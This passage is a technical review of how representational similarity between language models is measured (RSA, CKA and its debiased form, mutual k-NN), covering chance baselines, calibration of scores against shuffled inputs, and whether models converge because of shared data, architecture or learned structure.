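Other experiments changed the sentences that one model received while the other kept the originals. To test the effect of negation, Wu and Khosla used what they call counterfactual RSA. Model A supplies the distances between original sentences $x_i$ and $x_j$ as usual. Model B supplies the distance between each original sentence and the altered version $g(x_j)$ of every other one:

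$$D^{B,g}_{ij}=d\big(f_B(x_i),\,f_B(g(x_j))\big),\qquad i\neq j$$

Here $f_B$ gives the model's activations and $d$ is the distance between them. The score is the rank correlation between these distances and A's. If the alteration changes nothing, the score equals ordinary RSA, so any drop means that the altered property matters to the agreement.

| Change to one model's input | What it preserves | RSA before | RSA after |
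|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Meaning | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Words in random order | The words | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Content words only, in random order | The content words | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Negation added or removed | Most of the words | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Paraphrasing changes a prompt's words and syntax but keeps its meaning, and it lowers the score only slightly. Scrambling the same words halves the score, so agreement at this layer depends on more than which words are present. In the first layer, scrambled sentences score nearly as high as intact ones and higher than paraphrases. A comparison of early layers may therefore mainly show that two models received the same words.

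Only one of the two models received scrambled text, so the fall in RSA after scrambling does not show that the models represent such text differently. In a separate experiment with other sentences, both models received the same shuffled lists of content words, and RSA was 0.38. Much of the fall to about 0.2 is probably because a model represents a list of words differently from a sentence, which would lower the score even if both models represented the list alike.

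Wu and Khosla tested negation with pairs of sentences such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" and "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". The score barely changed when they swapped the people in "The president advised the doctor", reversed the order of two sentences, or changed which noun belongs to which clause. They conclude that the models' shared arrangement follows the logic of a sentence as well as its vocabulary.

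That conclusion is plausible, but the test doesn't fully support it. Swapping the president and the doctor keeps the same words, so averaging over tokens may hide much of the effect. Negation, however, replaces "a person" with "nobody". Wu and Khosla note that the effect of negation grows through the middle layers, which suggests that the different words are not the only cause, but they acknowledge that the changes to the prompts may alter several properties at once.

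The size of the fall in agreement may also be misleading if the collection mixes negated and positive sentences. Each alteration would then move a sentence from one side to the other along any direction that separates negated from positive sentences. Distances along that direction would be small in one model where they were large in the other, so negation would reduce the agreement rather than contribute nothing to it.

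In a last test, Wu and Khosla removed meaning by replacing the content words of 750 sentences with invented ones of similar length and spelling. They also removed sentence structure by listing the invented words in random order. Both models received the same version of each input. RSA was 0.34 for the sentences with invented words and 0.31 for the lists, compared with about 0.48 when just one word in a sentence was replaced.

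The score of 0.31 reflects agreement that doesn't depend on known words or grammar. Spelling and length are likely sources, much as final characters were for the random strings. We can't subtract 0.31 from the score for real sentences to find how much is due to meaning, because correlations don't add that way. But the result does mean that an RSA of 0.3 on ordinary text is not, by itself, evidence that two models understand the text alike.

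### What to report about the prompts

A reader needs to know the source of the prompts, their number and length, whether the researcher used a chat template, and how the prompts end. The endings matter most when the comparison uses last-token activations. Publishing the prompts would let others check for shared endings and other simple features.

If the prompts come from several sources, a study should report the overall score, the score within each source, and the number of prompts used for each score. A high overall score may show only that both models separate mathematics problems from film reviews. A study that compares groups of prompts should use groups of equal size and a debiased estimate, and should report the effective dimension of each group.

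For mutual k-NN, the number of prompts also affects how close a text must be to count as a neighbour. With $k=10$, the neighbours are the closest 5 per cent of a set of 200 texts but the closest 0.5 per cent of a set of 2,000. Shi and colleagues found that scores comparing image and language models stayed fairly stable when they increased $k$ in proportion to the number of inputs. A study that compares two prompt sets of different sizes should scale $k$ in the same way or use a sample of the larger set that matches the smaller one in size.

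It would also help to run the same models on lists of nonwords, matched in length to the real texts, to see how much similarity the form of the input can produce without its meaning. Running them on a second collection of ordinary prompts would show whether the ranking of model pairs holds for other prompts. If two models are the most similar pair on web text but not on instructions, any claim about their similarity has to be limited to a kind of text.

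## How much similarity arises by chance, and does the rest grow with model size?

Shuffling one model's inputs destroys any real correspondence with the other model, but ordinary CKA stays above zero. The permutation baseline is the average score over all possible shuffles. It has an exact formula, which shows why some models score higher by chance than others.

### The chance level of ordinary CKA

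Let $K$ and $L$ be the two layers' tables of similarities among the same $n$ prompts, computed from centred activations. Shuffling the prompts in $L$ breaks most of the match between the tables, but each prompt's similarity with itself stays on the diagonal. These diagonal entries are squared lengths, so they are never negative, and the numerator of CKA still includes the products of $K$'s diagonal entries with $L$'s.

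Write $\mathrm{tr}\,K$ for the sum of the diagonal of $K$. After a random shuffle, each diagonal entry of $K$ is multiplied on average by $\mathrm{tr}\,L/n$, so the diagonal contributes $\mathrm{tr}\,K\,\mathrm{tr}\,L/n$ to the numerator. Centring makes every row sum to zero, so the off-diagonal entries add up to $-\mathrm{tr}\,K$ in one table and $-\mathrm{tr}\,L$ in the other. There are $n(n-1)$ of them, and they contribute $\mathrm{tr}\,K\,\mathrm{tr}\,L/(n(n-1))$. The two parts together make

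$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,K\,\mathrm{tr}\,L}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{n-1}\right)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,K\,\mathrm{tr}\,L}{n-1}$$

Dividing by the norms of the tables gives the baseline:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{n-1},\qquad D_X=\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,K)^2}{\lVert K\rVert_F^2}$$

$D_X$ is the effective dimension of $X$, because the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues and the squared norm is the sum of their squares. Shi and colleagues give the same formula and note that statisticians have long known it for the RV coefficient. If both layers have an effective dimension of 200 and there are 1,024 inputs, the baseline is 200/1,023, or about 0.20.

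The four-prompt example confirms the formula. $X$ has an effective dimension of 1 and $Y$ of 2, so the formula gives a baseline of √2/3, or 0.47. Shuffling the prompts in $X$ splits them into two pairs in one of three equally likely ways. Pairing by topic or by form matches a column of $Y$ and scores 0.71. Pairing the cookery statement with the law question matches neither column and scores 0, so the average over the three pairings is also 0.47.

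A layer's width affects the baseline only through its effective dimension. A random matrix with 800 rows and 2,048 columns has an effective dimension of about 575, which is why two such matrices score 0.72. Real activations vary in far fewer directions, but their effective dimension can still grow with model size. In the first two layers of BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual language models, Shi and colleagues found an effective dimension of 134 for the smallest model and 242 to 249 for those with at least 1.7 billion parameters. If the effective dimensions of two models both increased from 134 to 249, their baseline on 1,024 inputs would rise from 0.13 to 0.24 without any gain in real similarity.

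Chance also inflates the score when the models do have something in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove this for two representations of width $d$ that share a signal. With a fixed number of inputs, ordinary CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, even if the true score is much lower. In their set-up, a true score of $c$ gives approximately

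$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{cn+d}{n+d}$$

Two corrections that use the same baseline can give different results. When the true score $c$ is 0.50 and $n$ and $d$ are both 1,024, CKA is 0.75 and the baseline is 0.50. Subtracting the baseline from CKA gives 0.25, which is too low. Dividing that difference by its maximum possible value, 1 − 0.50, recovers the true score.

Gröger and colleagues also found the effect of width in real networks. They compared vision models that differed in width but not in training, using the same 1,024 images each time. The threshold that scores on shuffled inputs rarely exceed rose with the models' total width, with a correlation of 0.88.

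Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that reasoning from random matrices explains why wider models look more alike. They propose that a wider layer has room for more feature directions at nearly right angles to one another, so the features interfere less and the models' real similarity increases. In 30 models, the feature directions that sparse autoencoders found were closer to right angles in wider models, while the raw activations were not. The two explanations are compatible. The shuffling correction uses a model's own activations without assuming that they resemble random numbers, and it should preserve any real similarity that comes with width.

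### How debiased CKA removes it

Almost all of the baseline comes from the diagonal, so debiased CKA leaves the diagonal out. The version that Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe recommend replaces the sum in the numerator with an unbiased estimate. Let $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ be the tables of dot products before centring, with zeros on the diagonal, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of $n$ ones. The estimate is

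$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\mathring K_{ij}\mathring L_{ij}+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1\right]$$

The last two terms do the work of centring. Ordinary centring would subtract averages that include the diagonal, which would carry each prompt's similarity with itself into the other entries. Debiased CKA is then

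$$\frac{H(K,L)}{\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}}$$

Debiasing lowers CKA from 0.71 to 0.50 in the four-prompt example. The three ways of grouping the shuffled prompts score 0.50, 0.50 and −1, which average to zero. With four prompts, individual shuffles score far from that average. With 1,024 inputs, Shi and colleagues' formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.0014, so even a debiased score of 0.02 would be well above chance.

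Mutual k-NN also has a chance baseline, but it is small and the same for every model. Two random sets of $k$ neighbours drawn from $n-1$ candidates share on average a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of their members, which is just under 0.01 for $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$ inputs.

### Searching for the best pair of layers

Many studies summarize an affinity matrix by its highest score. This can make deeper models look more similar, because two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers while two 80-layer models have 6,400. Gröger and colleagues demonstrated the effect with artificial models whose layers were independent random matrices. The highest CKA score was greater for models with 128 layers than for models with two layers.

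The number of layer pairs probably matters less in practice. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.0014, the best of 100 independent scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above it, a difference of about 0.002. Neighbouring layers of real models are also similar, so searching them adds fewer independent scores than pairs.

The differences in baseline between layers matter more. Shi and colleagues shuffled the inputs for 136 pairs of language and vision models and recorded the highest ordinary CKA score across layer pairs after each shuffle. On average, this score was only 0.00006 above the baseline of the layer pair with the highest baseline. The search therefore raises the chance level mainly by including a layer with a large effective dimension. Shi and colleagues did this analysis after seeing their main results, but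 the gap is so small that the conclusion seems safe for these models.

### Does similarity grow after calibration?

Huh and colleagues based their claim of convergence mainly on comparisons between language models and vision models. They used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions, and each row represented an image in the vision model and its caption in the language model. For the language models, they averaged the activations over the caption's tokens. They computed mutual k-NN with $k=10$ for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted web text better had higher scores. With CKA, they reported only a "very weak trend", even between models of the same modality. Bangachev and colleagues quote this remark as one of the puzzles about the convergence hypothesis.

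Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs, and corrected each pair's best score for chance. Their calibration has four steps:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score, $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and find the highest score again. Repeat this 200 to 500 times.
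3. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the value 95 per cent of the way up the list as the threshold $\tau$.
4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$T_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\mathrm{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

The largest BLOOMZ model, for example, has an average best CKA of 0.384 with the vision models and a threshold of 0.184, which gives a calibrated score of about 0.25. The smallest has an average best CKA of 0.336 and a threshold of 0.135, which gives about 0.23. Calibration therefore removes most of the difference between them.

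To measure growth, Gröger and colleagues ranked the language models by performance and correlated this ranking with the similarity scores.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

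They conclude that the growth in similarity with model size largely disappears for global measures but persists for neighbourhoods. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall arrangement. This conclusion concerns only the growth in similarity. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, and language models can agree more globally than locally, as Wu and Khosla found, even if only their local agreement is growing.

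The high correlation for CKA before calibration does not necessarily contradict the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw, because a correlation measures how steadily the score rises with performance, not how much it rises. Across the BLOOMZ models, the best CKA rises by less than 0.05 while the number of parameters grows nearly thirteenfold.

The result for debiased CKA is harder to explain. Its baseline is already zero, so the threshold should be tiny and calibration should barely change the trend. When Shi and colleagues used the same estimator on 187 pairs, the correlation barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.36. They could not identify the source of the disagreement. Until someone does, the fall from 0.65 to −0.01 is weak evidence that chance produced the original trend.

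Gröger and colleagues also argue that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. Their evidence is a version of CKA whose kernel counts only very close inputs as similar. After calibration, it showed no significant similarity for most pairs of models. But its scores before calibration were near 1, which suggests that the kernel was so narrow that each input resembled only itself. With such a kernel, any two models have nearly the same similarity table, and shuffling hardly changes it, so the test would miss agreement on local distances even if it existed.

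### Why the order of the steps matters

Shi and colleagues tested whether the calibration itself could remove a real trend. They compared 17 vision models with four families of language models on the same Wikipedia captions. Their trend statistic is computed within one family at a time:

$$\mathrm{Tr}=\frac{1}{17}\sum_{v=1}^{17}\rho\big(\text{size},\,s_v\big)$$

Here $s_v$ is the list of scores of the family's language models with vision model $v$, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation between those scores and the models' sizes. If three models of increasing size score 0.30, 0.35 and 0.33, $\rho$ is 0.5. The statistic reaches 1 when the score with every vision model rises at each increase in size, however small the rise.

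The table gives the trend for the best pair of layers and for layers fixed in advance. Calibrated scores use the formula above.

| Family and sizes | Best pair, CKA | Best pair, calibrated CKA | Middle layers, calibrated CKA | Last layers, calibrated CKA | Best pair, debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 0.56B to 7.1B | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA-1, 7B to 30B | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 | −0.38 |
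| OpenLLaMA, 3B to 13B | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Calibrating the best score removes or reverses the trend with model size in three of the four families, which agrees with Gröger and colleagues' conclusion. But at fixed depth, the calibrated trend is positive in all four.

BLOOMZ shows how this can happen. Most of the best scores come from the last tenth of the language model, but the highest baseline is usually in its first two layers. When the inputs are shuffled, the search therefore picks an early layer, so the threshold comes from a different layer than the real score. That threshold rises by 0.048 from the smallest model to the largest, exactly as much as the best score, but the threshold for the pair of layers with the best score stays between 0.107 and 0.121.

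Calibrating every pair of layers against its own shuffled scores before taking the maximum avoids this mismatch, and changes the trend along BLOOMZ from −0.02 to 0.80. Searching only the second half of the language model also restores the trend, which is 0.89 (p = 0.017) after subtracting the mean shuffled score. Both analyses came after the first BLOOMZ result, so they help explain that result but are weaker evidence for a general rule.

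The order makes little difference along LLaMA-1, where the best scores and the highest baselines both lie in late layers. The trend is −0.88 when calibration comes first. From the 7B to the 30B model, the best score rises by 0.014 while the threshold rises by 0.033. Debiased CKA also declines slightly for the best pair, although it rises steadily at both fixed depths. The trend in this family therefore depends on whether we compare the most similar layers or layers at a given depth.

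Both orders have drawbacks. Calibrating the maximum is a valid test of whether two models share anything, because it repeats the whole search on shuffled data. But it is a less reliable measure of how much they share, because a layer that played no part in the original score can lower the calibrated one. Calibrating first fixes that problem, but the best of many calibrated scores can still be above zero by chance, as Gröger and colleagues showed with their artificial models. Using debiased CKA at layers chosen in advance avoids both problems.

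### How firm are the trends?

The results for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA come from only three language models each. Three sizes can be ordered in only six ways, so no trend with size in either family can have an exact p-value below 1/6. Averaging over 17 vision models makes the estimated trend more precise but adds no language models. The larger LLaMA-1 models also differ from the smaller ones in depth and width, and the 30B model was trained on more text.

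Pythia is the better test because its seven sizes were trained on the same data in the same order. Before downloading the models, Shi and colleagues predicted that calibration would lower the trend by at least 0.10. It fell by only 0.03, to 0.89 (p = 0.004). Each doubling of parameters raised the best score by 0.024 and the threshold by 0.006. In this family, CKA with vision models therefore grows by more than chance explains, even after the calibration that removes the trend elsewhere.

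However, that result depends on how the researchers prepared the activations. Following Huh and colleagues, they clipped extreme values and then scaled every vector to the same length. When they skipped the clipping, the calibrated trend for the best pair along Pythia fell to −0.06. Along BLOOMZ, where they subtracted the mean shuffled score, the trend at the middle layers went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual k-NN without clipping. A few extreme values can therefore determine whether similarity appears to grow or shrink, even with neighbourhood measures such as mutual k-NN.

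Shi and colleagues also tried to reproduce the pooled correlation that Gröger and colleagues report. Over 187 pairs, calibration lowered it from 0.50 to 0.40 for CKA and left it at 0.51 for mutual k-NN. This contrast between the measures is in the expected direction but much smaller than Gröger and colleagues report, and its confidence interval includes zero. Shi and colleagues did not include the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

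One of their secondary results supports the Aristotelian view without any search over layers. When they varied the size of the vision model and compared only last layers, the trend after subtracting the mean shuffled score was 0.71 for mutual k-NN and −0.04 for CKA. Subtraction can understate growth when the baseline rises, as in the example with a true score of 0.50, so debiased CKA would make the comparison fairer. We therefore can't yet say whether global similarity still grows with model size after we correct for chance.

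There is more evidence that local similarity grows, but the growth depends on the captions. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models, including newer Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with the vision model DINOv3. They correlated the best mutual k-NN score with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The correlation was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.26, which is not significant, on another set of short captions. On DOCCI, which has long, detailed captions, it was 0.66 both before and after calibration.

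When Herbst and colleagues cut the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so length alone does not explain the difference. They suggest that the trend appears only when captions are accurate and informative. On DOCCI, similarity also rose with accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge (a correlation of 0.73), but not significantly with accuracy on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. A language model can evidently get better at mathematics without grouping captions any more like a vision model groups the pictures.

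### The missing comparison between language models

All the calibrated trends above come from comparisons of language models with vision models. Gröger and colleagues also compared language models with video models. None of these studies reports how chance-corrected similarity between two language models changes as the models grow.

Herbst and colleagues include one pair of text models, Qwen3-8B and the embedding model NV-Embed-v2. Many pairs of the two models' early and middle layers have a mutual k-NN of around 0.5 on the Wikipedia captions, compared with at most 0.14 between Qwen3-8B and DINOv3. The chance baseline is 0.01, so chance explains almost none of either score. But with only one pair of text models, we can't tell whether similarity grows with model size.

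The closest evidence on size is Brown and colleagues' study of the Pythia family, where debiased CKA did not rise steadily with model size. Bangachev and colleagues provide an indirect reason to expect some growth. They compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words, and the models agreed more on the more frequent words. If more examples of a word make its representation less noisy, models trained on more text might agree more. This would be an effect of training data rather than model size, though the two usually increase together.

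The vision–language results may not carry over to pairs of language models. Two language models receive the same words, so they can agree on surface features as well as content. Their similarity may start high and have little room to grow, or agreement on surface features may stay constant while agreement on content increases with model size.

The chance baseline for CKA rises by a factor of 1.41 when the effective dimension of one model doubles, and by a factor of 2 when both double. A rise in ordinary CKA from pairs of small models to pairs of large models would therefore be weaker evidence of convergence than the same rise with one model held fixed.

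A direct test could compare the seven Pythia models with a fixed set of models from other developers. Measuring debiased CKA and mutual k-NN at several relative depths, with and without clipping, would show whether either kind of similarity grows with model size. Repeating the test with pairs in which both models increase in size would more closely test the original claim that capable models converge with one another.

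## Is the similarity learned, or does it come from shared architecture and data?

Two language models can be more similar than chance for several reasons. Huh and colleagues attribute the similarity to a common world that each model learns to represent. The models may also have learned from much of the same text, since most developers use the same web pages. Their architecture might make them process any input similarly, even before training. Finally, the prompts may have surface properties, such as shared words or endings, that almost any network would preserve.

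The explanations differ in when they predict high similarity:

| Source of similarity | Untrained models | Models trained on separate texts about the same world | Trained models of different designs | Nonsense prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common world | Low | High | High | Low |
| Overlapping training text | Low | Low | High, if they share text | Low |
| A common architecture | High | High, if they share a design | Low | High |
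| Surface properties of the prompts | High | High | High | High |

All four may contribute, so we need to know how much similarity is left when we remove one of them.

### What untrained models have in common

An untrained model has random weights, so any similarity between two of them must come from their design or their inputs. This control differs from the permutation baseline, which also destroys any agreement on surface properties. Usama and Chang compared trained and untrained versions of their 14 models on the same 800 problems:

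| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Overlap between nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |

They conclude that models start out similar and become less so with training, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data statistics. If so, the Platonic representation hypothesis is wrong that models converge.

The CKA scores alone are weak evidence for this, because Usama and Chang use the ordinary formula, which is biased upward. With 800 prompts, two random matrices with 4,096 columns would score about 0.84. If the untrained models' activations vary almost as evenly as random numbers, bias could account for nearly all of their 0.864. Training usually concentrates the variance in fewer directions, which would lower the score even if the real similarity stayed the same. Debiased CKA might therefore give the trained models a higher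 score than the untrained ones.

Words shared between prompts might explain the neighbour overlap, but bias cannot, since chance would give an overlap of about 0.01. An untrained model assigns each token a random vector, and in a wide layer these vectors are nearly at right angles. Its attention is also close to uniform, so the vector at the last position is roughly a mixture of the last token's vector and the average of all the tokens' vectors, each passed through random weights. Two prompts that share many tokens therefore end up close together.

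For example, "How many apples are left?" and "How many pears are left?" share five of their six tokens. If every token has a random vector of the same length, the averages for the two questions have a cosine similarity of about 5/6, or 0.83. A question that shares no tokens with them would score about 0. Another untrained model with different random vectors would give nearly the same numbers. Prompts from one benchmark often share such phrases, and prompts that end in the same token would be even more similar, much like Wolfram and Schein's random strings with shared endings.

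If the similarity between untrained models comes from word overlap between prompts, their score reflects the prompts more than the Transformer architecture, since any network that roughly preserves word counts would produce it. One test would be to scramble the words within each prompt, which should barely change scores between untrained models but lower scores between trained ones. Another would be to apply the correction Cui and colleagues proposed for images, using a table of word overlap instead of pixel similarity.

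Even if CKA is lower after training, the remaining similarity may also be learned rather than left over from the untrained models. Suppose that two untrained models each match a table of word overlap with a cosine of 0.93 and have nothing else in common. Their CKA is 0.93 × 0.93, or 0.86. After training, they might instead each match a table of similarities in meaning with a cosine of 0.78 and share nothing else. Their CKA would then be 0.61, all of it learned. Comparing each trained model with its own untrained version would show how much of the original arrangement survives.

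The trained score of 0.612 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other scores for trained models, which are 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep ones. It could be an average over all layers, since a set of late layers scores only 0.274, but the paper does not say which layers it covers. If the untrained models score about 0.864 at every depth, training raises the similarity of the middle layers from about 0.864 to 0.944.

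### Other untrained controls

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found the opposite result for neighbours. It compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B, a decoder-only model, with those of the encoder in FLAN-T5-base. The inputs were 12 pairs of related concepts and 12 pairs of synonyms, chosen so that the two members of each pair look different.

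| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.013 to 0.015 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Mutual k-NN | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.18 to 0.30 |

The high CKA for untrained models is probably a bias caused by having too few rows. The 24 pairs provide at most 48 rows, and two random matrices with 48 rows and 768 columns, the width of FLAN-T5-base, would have a CKA of about 0.94. Procrustes scores are also close to 1 for random matrices with so few rows.

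Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the very low trained scores to a few dimensions with large activations, and the numbers support this. With 48 rows, the chance average of ordinary CKA is at least 1/47, or about 0.021, and it is that low only when both models have an effective dimension of 1. A score of about 0.014 therefore suggests that one or two directions dominate each model and that these directions have little in common.

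Training made the models three to six times as similar by mutual k-NN, the more useful measure here. The difference from Usama and Chang's result may come from the inputs. Benchmark problems share many words, while these concepts share few, so there is little word overlap to make untrained models' representations similar. The difference may also come from architecture, because Usama and Chang compared only decoders, which might be more alike before training than a decoder and an encoder. Running untrained decoders on the concept pairs would help separate the two explanations.

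This is a small, single-author study that tested only one pair of models in its untrained comparison, and AI agents wrote and ran the code. It does not outweigh a comparison of 14 models, but it shows that untrained models are not always more similar than trained ones.

Outside language modelling, *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained self-supervised encoders are 30 to 100 times as similar as randomly initialized ones. CKA cannot exceed 1, so the untrained networks must have scored below about 0.03 on that measure. Scores for untrained networks therefore range from below about 0.03 to 0.864, and they evidently depend so much on the inputs and the estimator that each study needs its own untrained control.

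### Does overlapping training data make models more similar?

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of shared data directly in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of small networks and controlled how much training data the two networks in each pair shared. They used image classifiers, an image-generating autoencoder, and nanoGPT, a small decoder-only language model.

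For the language models, they cut a collection of text, either Shakespeare or simple children's stories, into 80 equal blocks and assigned the blocks to two training sets. The share of blocks that appeared in both sets ranged from 0 to 1. They repeated the training with six random seeds and computed CKA on held-out text from the same collection and on Wikipedia text that neither model had seen.

CKA rose as the models' training data overlapped more, on both kinds of text and for the image classifiers. The autoencoder followed the same trend with a few exceptions. Because the researchers set the overlap themselves and kept the architecture and the amount of data fixed, this is causal evidence that shared data makes small models more alike.

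A rise in CKA with overlap doesn't show how much of the similarity depends on overlap. CKA could rise from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.8 to 0.9, and overlapping text would be the main source of similarity only in the first case. For the Platonic representation hypothesis, the score at zero overlap matters more than the slope. Even with no overlap, two halves of Shakespeare share an author, vocabulary and subjects, so the two training sets still have similar statistics.

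Li and colleagues also varied the tasks. They trained each language model on up to three collections, such as stories, code and textbooks, and changed how many collections the two models being compared shared. CKA again rose as the models shared more collections, but changing the tasks also changed the data.

The experiment that separates learned similarity from the effects of shared architecture and data used only image classifiers. Two classifiers saw the same pictures, each showing a coloured shape and a digit, but the overlap between their tasks varied. At the lowest overlap, one learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the highest, both learned to name the shape, digit and colour together. CKA rose with task overlap, but so did the number of classes, from 8 for the first classifier and 10 for the second to 800 for both. A network that has to distinguish 800 classes probably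 uses more directions than one that distinguishes 8, which raises the chance level of ordinary CKA, so some of the increase may be bias.

To compare the effects, they computed the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how well knowing one helps to predict the other:

| What the two models shared more of | Mutual information with CKA |
|---|---|
| Data | 0.360 |
| Task, with the same pictures | 0.566 |
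| Data and task together | 0.747 |

They take this to mean that sharing both has the strongest effect, but mutual information measures how reliably CKA changes, not how much. A steady rise in CKA from 0.80 to 0.82 could score higher than a noisy rise from 0.3 to 0.6. The middle figure also comes from one kind of classifier on one image dataset, while the others average over several kinds of model.

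These experiments do not test the role of architecture, because the two models in each pair had the same design. Comparisons between designs have given mixed results. Cárdenas Piepereit found higher CKA among three decoder-only models than between any of them and FLAN-T5, but did not find this separation with mutual k-NN.

### Shared attributes, linearly encoded

If similarity is learned, we need to explain why separate training runs would arrange their representations the same way. Huh and colleagues suggest that models converge on a table of pointwise mutual information. Each entry compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance, and is the logarithm of that ratio. If two words each appear in 1 of 20 passages and both appear in 1 of 100, they occur together four times as often as they would by chance, so their entry is the natural logarithm of 4, or about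 1.39.

Bangachev and colleagues raise several objections. Different training sets may have different tables, and a table covering billions of items may be too complex to fit in a few thousand dimensions. Some models trained to match related items do learn such a table, but it is less clear how relevant this is to language models.

They propose instead that every input has a short list of attributes, and that models encode the same list in different ways. A sentence about a wet dog might have the attributes "animal", "water" and "outdoors". In their model, the activation vector for input $x$ is

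$$f(x)=A\,\big(z(x)\odot m(x)\big)+\eta$$

where $z(x)$ contains a 1 for each attribute that applies and a 0 for each that doesn't. The vector $m(x)$ gives the strength of each attribute, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The columns of $A$ are the directions in which the network encodes the attributes, and $\eta$ is noise. Only $z$ is the same for every model.

If the directions in $A$ are nearly at right angles and the noise is small, the dot product of two inputs depends mainly on the attributes they share. Inputs that share many attributes are then neighbours in every model. The strengths can still differ between models, so the overall arrangement may not match. This would explain why similarity is easier to find among neighbours than across whole representations.

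The account makes three predictions, which Bangachev and colleagues tested on 30 representations from language, text-embedding, image and multimodal models:

- Extracting the attributes should increase agreement. They used sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on image captions and the matching pictures. Mutual k-NN was usually higher for these features than for the original activations, especially between text and image models. The exceptions were mostly pairs with the same kind of input, so this is weaker evidence for pairs of language models.
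- Removing a model's own bias should increase agreement. Subtracting the mean activation did so for every pair.
- Noise should shrink with a word's frequency as ordinary sampling error does, so that a word four times as frequent has half as much. The higher agreement on frequent words between language models and text-embedding models followed this pattern closely.

The last result is the best evidence that the similarity is learned. The equation also describes an untrained model fairly well if the attributes are the words in the prompt and the columns of $A$ are their random vectors. Sparse features from untrained networks might therefore agree too, and a control with such networks would show how much. But an untrained model has no information about how common a word is. Rare words tend to split into more tokens, which could affect even random networks, but the pattern persisted when Bangachev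 and colleagues used only words that are a single token in every model, and it also persisted within one part of speech.

They also tried to predict the similarity of all 435 pairs from the models' properties. Similarity increased with the amount of text seen by whichever model in the pair was trained on less. This fits the noise explanation, but models trained on more text are also likely to have more text in common.

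### An artificial language with a hidden hierarchy

The other account starts from how text is produced. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, assume that each sentence has a hidden tree, with abstract content at the top and words at the bottom. In their model, two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have different rules and symbols for the lower ones.

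They built artificial languages with this property. Each sentence starts from one symbol, which expands into two, each of which expands into two more, and so on for four levels, producing 16 tokens. Each language has 16 possible symbols at each level, and each symbol can expand in four ways. To make a pair of translations, they generate the upper part of a tree once and complete it separately in each language.

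For such a language, the best way to predict the next token is belief propagation, which combines the tokens seen so far into probabilities for the hidden symbols, working up the tree, and then works back down to the next token. If successive layers carry out these steps, early layers should represent language-specific features, middle layers should represent shared content, and late layers should represent language-specific features again. Similarity between translations should therefore peak in the middle layers and be higher for languages that share more levels.

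Doshi and colleagues tested this with eight-layer Transformers. They measured how highly the nearest neighbours in one representation rank in the other, and checked the results with mutual k-NN. As predicted, similarity peaked in the middle layers and was higher for closer languages. The same pattern held for two models trained separately, one on each language. The languages share no tokens and all sentences have the same length, so overlapping text, shared words and sentence length cannot explain the result.

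Shared architecture alone can't explain the similarity, because models trained on few sentences showed little of it. The similarity emerged as the training set grew. According to the theory, this happens because a model learns the lower levels first and needs more examples to reach the levels that both languages share.

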